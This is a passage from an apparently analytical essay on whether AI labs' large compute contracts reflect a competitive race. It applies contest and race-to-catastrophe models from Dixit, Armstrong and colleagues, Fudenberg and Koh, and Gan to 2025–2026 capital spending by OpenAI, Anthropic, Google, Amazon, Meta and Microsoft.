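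| Lab that commits first | Its spending | Each rival's spending | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal labs (400 each) | Stays at 100 | Stays at 100 | Stays at 100 |
| Underdog (400 against 900) | Falls from 85 to 44 | Falls from 192 to 156 | Rises from 38 to 44 |
| Favourite (900 against 400) | Rises from 192 to 400 | Falls from 85 to 0 | Rises from 431 to 500 |
| One of three equal labs (400 each) | Rises from 89 to 150 | Falls from 89 to 75 | Rises from 44 to 50 |
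| One of five equal labs (400 each) | Rises from 64 to 175 | Falls from 64 to 44 | Rises from 16 to 25 |

The favourite can end the contest by committing 400, the full value of the prize to its rival. The underdog does better by visibly holding back, because the favourite then commits less. Dixit found that when there are several contestants, any one of them gains by committing to more, as long as none of its rivals is more likely than not to win.

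That last case may be the closest to AI, where at least five companies were training leading models in late 2026. If none of them had better than even odds, the theory favours a large early commitment and predicts that each rival will cut back, by about a third in the five-lab example. Total spending still rises, from 320 to 350. But the prediction depends on one lab clearly moving first, which is doubtful when several sign large contracts in the same months.

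Experiments give the theory some support. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than they would have without the commitment, and that underdogs often chose the best response. Together, the contestants also spent a significantly larger share of the prize's value when one could commit.

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) shows that Dixit's two-player conclusions hold for a wide family of contests, provided the contestants turn effort into results in the same way. If they don't, the favourite may stop matching its rival. AI labs probably differ in this respect, since Meta's Muse Spark matched an older model with less than a tenth of the compute.

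Assuming a single prize also exaggerates what is at stake in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both had revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year in 2026, so coming second is still valuable. The V in the formula should therefore be only what a lab gains by leading instead of following. The smaller that gain is, the more AI resembles an ordinary market, where rivals build less when someone else builds more.

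### Racing when speed is dangerous

In the models so far, a lab that loses the race loses only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) added the risk that the winner causes a disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

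A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. How much it cuts depends on its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the report's formulas.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
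|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when capability matters more than cutting corners (a higher μ) and when the teams are less hostile. More teams usually make things worse. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the danger in these examples, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

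Teams can't buy capability in this model, but it suggests how a compute commitment might affect safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster. If a rival matches the leader's compute and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. A compute commitment would therefore let the leader be more careful if rivals couldn't match it. If they did, every team would have more compute but no more room for caution.

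The teams in that model choose once, so they can't respond if a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The most advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose continuing while its rival stands still would raise a firm's profits by 10% a year. If the risk of disaster is 6% a year, the firm continues. Once the risk passes 10%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too.

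If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then find it best to stop too. But if firms learn this too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh begin from remarks at Davos in January 2026, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

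Compute contracts could undermine this kind of trust. If a rival concludes from a lab's $900 billion of obligations that the lab can't afford to stop, the rival has less reason to stop, even if the contracts don't actually bind the lab. Anthropic's delayed training run should have weakened that impression a little.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can slow down, pause and resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and both firms can keep to the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last.

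Their middle case shows why a slowdown by one firm can fail. In one example, both firms would do better if both kept pace with safety, but a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced immediately. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If safety advances at half a firm's top speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds.

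Development has no direct cost in this model, so firms save no money by pausing. This fits a lab with take-or-pay contracts fairly well. A lab that had not yet ordered its chips would have an extra reason to slow down, because it would save the cost of the chips.

### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much competition speeds up AI labs. In the model, three labs divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize for all three. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

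| | Three labs racing | One common rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the labs' joint profit, so even selfish labs would prefer it if it bound them all. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their compute for research.

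The gap is so large because a racing lab requires a much larger reduction in risk before it will wait. Acting together, the labs would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 offset the ordinary loss from getting money later, another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only its own third of the danger, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest.

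The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is less certain. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of it. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan also tested what happens when one lab holds back alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down as well, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is a little over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The other labs don't respond to small changes near the starting point, much as two equal labs in the simple contest barely react to each other.

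Larger safety budgets don't remove the incentive to race either. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

### What the models leave out

Of these models of dangerous races, none lets a lab buy capacity that it can't get rid of.

| Model | What each competitor chooses | How compute enters |
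|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Not at all; capability is random |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Not at all |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How fast to advance at each moment | Not at all; pausing and resuming are free |
| Gan | What share of compute goes to research | It doubles every six months, whatever the lab does |

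Dixit's two models come closer. One has capacity that can't be resold and the other has effort committed in advance, but neither includes a shared danger. Gan mentions a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues in which racing developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance. A model of the AI contracts would also need to include exit terms, resale, and delivery that comes years after signing.

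Two companion papers by Gan hint at what such a model might show. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines how a lab should divide a committed stock of compute. If finishing a research programme frees chips that can serve customers at once, finishing early is worth more, so slowing research loses more value. In the paper's main case, a regulator that wants extra safety compute should then take it from the compute that serves customers. If the freed chips can't serve customers, delay loses less value, and the regulator should take the compute from capability research.

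Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to a pause but keep adding compute. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of new chips, it would need less than six months, which leaves little time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. AI labs that paused would face a similar problem, because their suppliers would keep delivering chips the labs had already ordered.

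### What rivals did next

The next table lists large announcements and the changes in spending plans that followed. The figures for 2025 come from the companies' announcements and earnings calls. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four largest spenders' plans for 2026.

| Date | Large announcement | Next changes in others' plans |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launch Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years | Within three weeks, Meta plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, Google about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion |
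| July 2025 | Meta announces Prometheus and Hyperion | Google raises its plan for 2025 to about $85 billion |
| September and October 2025 | OpenAI's deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | Google raises its plan to $91–93 billion, Amazon to about $125 billion and Meta to at least $70 billion; Microsoft forecasts faster growth in spending; Anthropic arranges to use up to a million Google chips |
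| April and May 2026 | Anthropic's agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and SpaceX | By July, all four of the largest spenders have raised their plans for 2026, and OpenAI has raised its forecast to 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion |
| September to November 2026 | Reports and filings reveal Anthropic's commitments, $900.9 billion by November | In October, Google and Amazon keep their plans, Meta raises the bottom of its range and Microsoft trims its plan |

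None of these companies announced that it was building less because a rival was building more. Stargate or Anthropic's contracts may have slowed the growth in rivals' plans, but they did not reverse it. A company that raised its plan by $20 billion might otherwise have raised it by $40 billion.

But the order of events is weak evidence that the announcements provoked anyone. Zuckerberg gave Meta's figure three days after Stargate, too soon for Meta to have drawn up a new budget in response. On 3 January, before Stargate, Microsoft had already announced $80 billion of spending on AI data centres for its financial year. Large companies revise their plans when they publish quarterly results, so some revision will always follow soon after a big announcement.

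The changes during 2026 also look alike across companies.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | In July | In October | Spent in July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
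| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

Between January and July, Amazon and Meta raised their spending plans by 10% and Google by 11%, using the middle of each range. These similar increases could reflect either matching or higher prices that all three companies faced. If memory accounts for 47% of the enlarged plans, as TrendForce's estimate suggests, a rise of about 25% in its price would explain the whole increase, with no extra computing power. Contract prices for conventional memory rose by more than that in the second quarter alone.

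Suppliers also do some of the spending to fulfill the labs' own contracts. When Anthropic orders compute from Google or Amazon, the supplier has to build or rent the capacity. Google's capital spending may therefore rise after Anthropic signs because Google is filling the order, even if it doesn't want to catch up with Anthropic.

Google also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's total, and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchases cover inventory and energy as well as equipment, so they aren't directly comparable with a lab's compute contracts. But Google gave these figures on an ordinary earnings call, which suggests that a company can make commitments this large without trying to draw attention to them.

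### The shortfall in autumn 2026

The four companies together spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. But Microsoft's $45.2 billion was below its own forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*) and $5.5 billion below Wall Street's expectations (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft’s (NASDAQ: MSFT) $5.5B Capex Miss Hammers Neocloud Shares*).

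Microsoft wasn't retreating from its rivals. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The late deliveries also led Microsoft to cut its plan for the year by $5 billion, but it expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was also reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

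Intel also could not ship enough products to meet demand because it lacked packaging, memory and other components (EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits*, 2026). Meta could fall short of its spending range for 2026, since reaching even the bottom would require about $49 billion in the last quarter, 41% more than in the third. A company that misses such a target may simply have been unable to get the equipment.

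Money was becoming tighter as well. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. The shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13% in a day, although slower growth in its search business was partly to blame. The companies still told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

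### Telling a reaction from a common cause

Rising demand for AI gives every lab a reason to expand, even if it ignores the others, and scarce chips and power give it a reason to order early. To an outsider, the labs then seem to match each other's commitments.

The simple contest shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the prize doubles from 400 to 800 for both labs. Each raises its spending from 100 to 200, which looks like perfect matching. But if one lab had stayed at 100, the other would still have gone up to about 183. The larger prize alone therefore explains about 83 of each lab's extra 100, and the reaction to the rival explains only about 17.

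Something similar probably happened in 2025 and 2026. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%. That growth would have justified much of the building without any race. There are also signs of rivalry, such as OpenAI's claim to investors that it was ahead of Anthropic in compute. Shared demand and shortages therefore look like the larger cause of the building, though nobody has measured how much rivalry added.

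Better evidence would come from situations in which the two explanations predict different things.

| What to observe | If labs react to each other | If they share the same causes |
|---|---|---|
| One lab's plans change for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a refused permit | Its rivals change their plans too | Its rivals carry on as before |
| Cloud companies that don't train leading models | They expand less than the labs do | They expand about as much |
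| The use of the extra compute | More of it goes to research and training | More of it goes to serving customers |
| Internal planning papers | Rivals' capacity affects the decision | Customers and supply decide it |
| Demand weakens and rents fall | A lab keeps expanding while its rivals do | Every lab cuts back |

Microsoft's late deliveries are close to the first of these situations, because they were not caused by a loss of demand. Google and Amazon left their plans for the year unchanged at about the same time, but they had little time to react, and $5 billion is less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending.

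Comparing the labs with cloud companies is hard because many cloud companies build for the labs. Oracle, for example, has no leading model of its own but expanded largely to fill orders from OpenAI and a few others. A fair comparison would leave out capacity that a lab ordered.

Serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending, which gives some support to the idea of a race. But a company that expected demand to keep growing would also invest in better models to sell, so a change in that share after a rival's announcement would be stronger evidence. Planning papers like DuPont's would be more direct evidence, but no comparable set is public for the AI labs.

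A slump would be the clearest test of whether demand or a race drives the labs' commitments. If rents fell and the labs cut back together, the driver was probably demand. If a lab kept signing contracts because its rivals had not stopped, that would be strong evidence of a race. Share prices fell in October 2026, but this did not provide the test because customers were still waiting for capacity.
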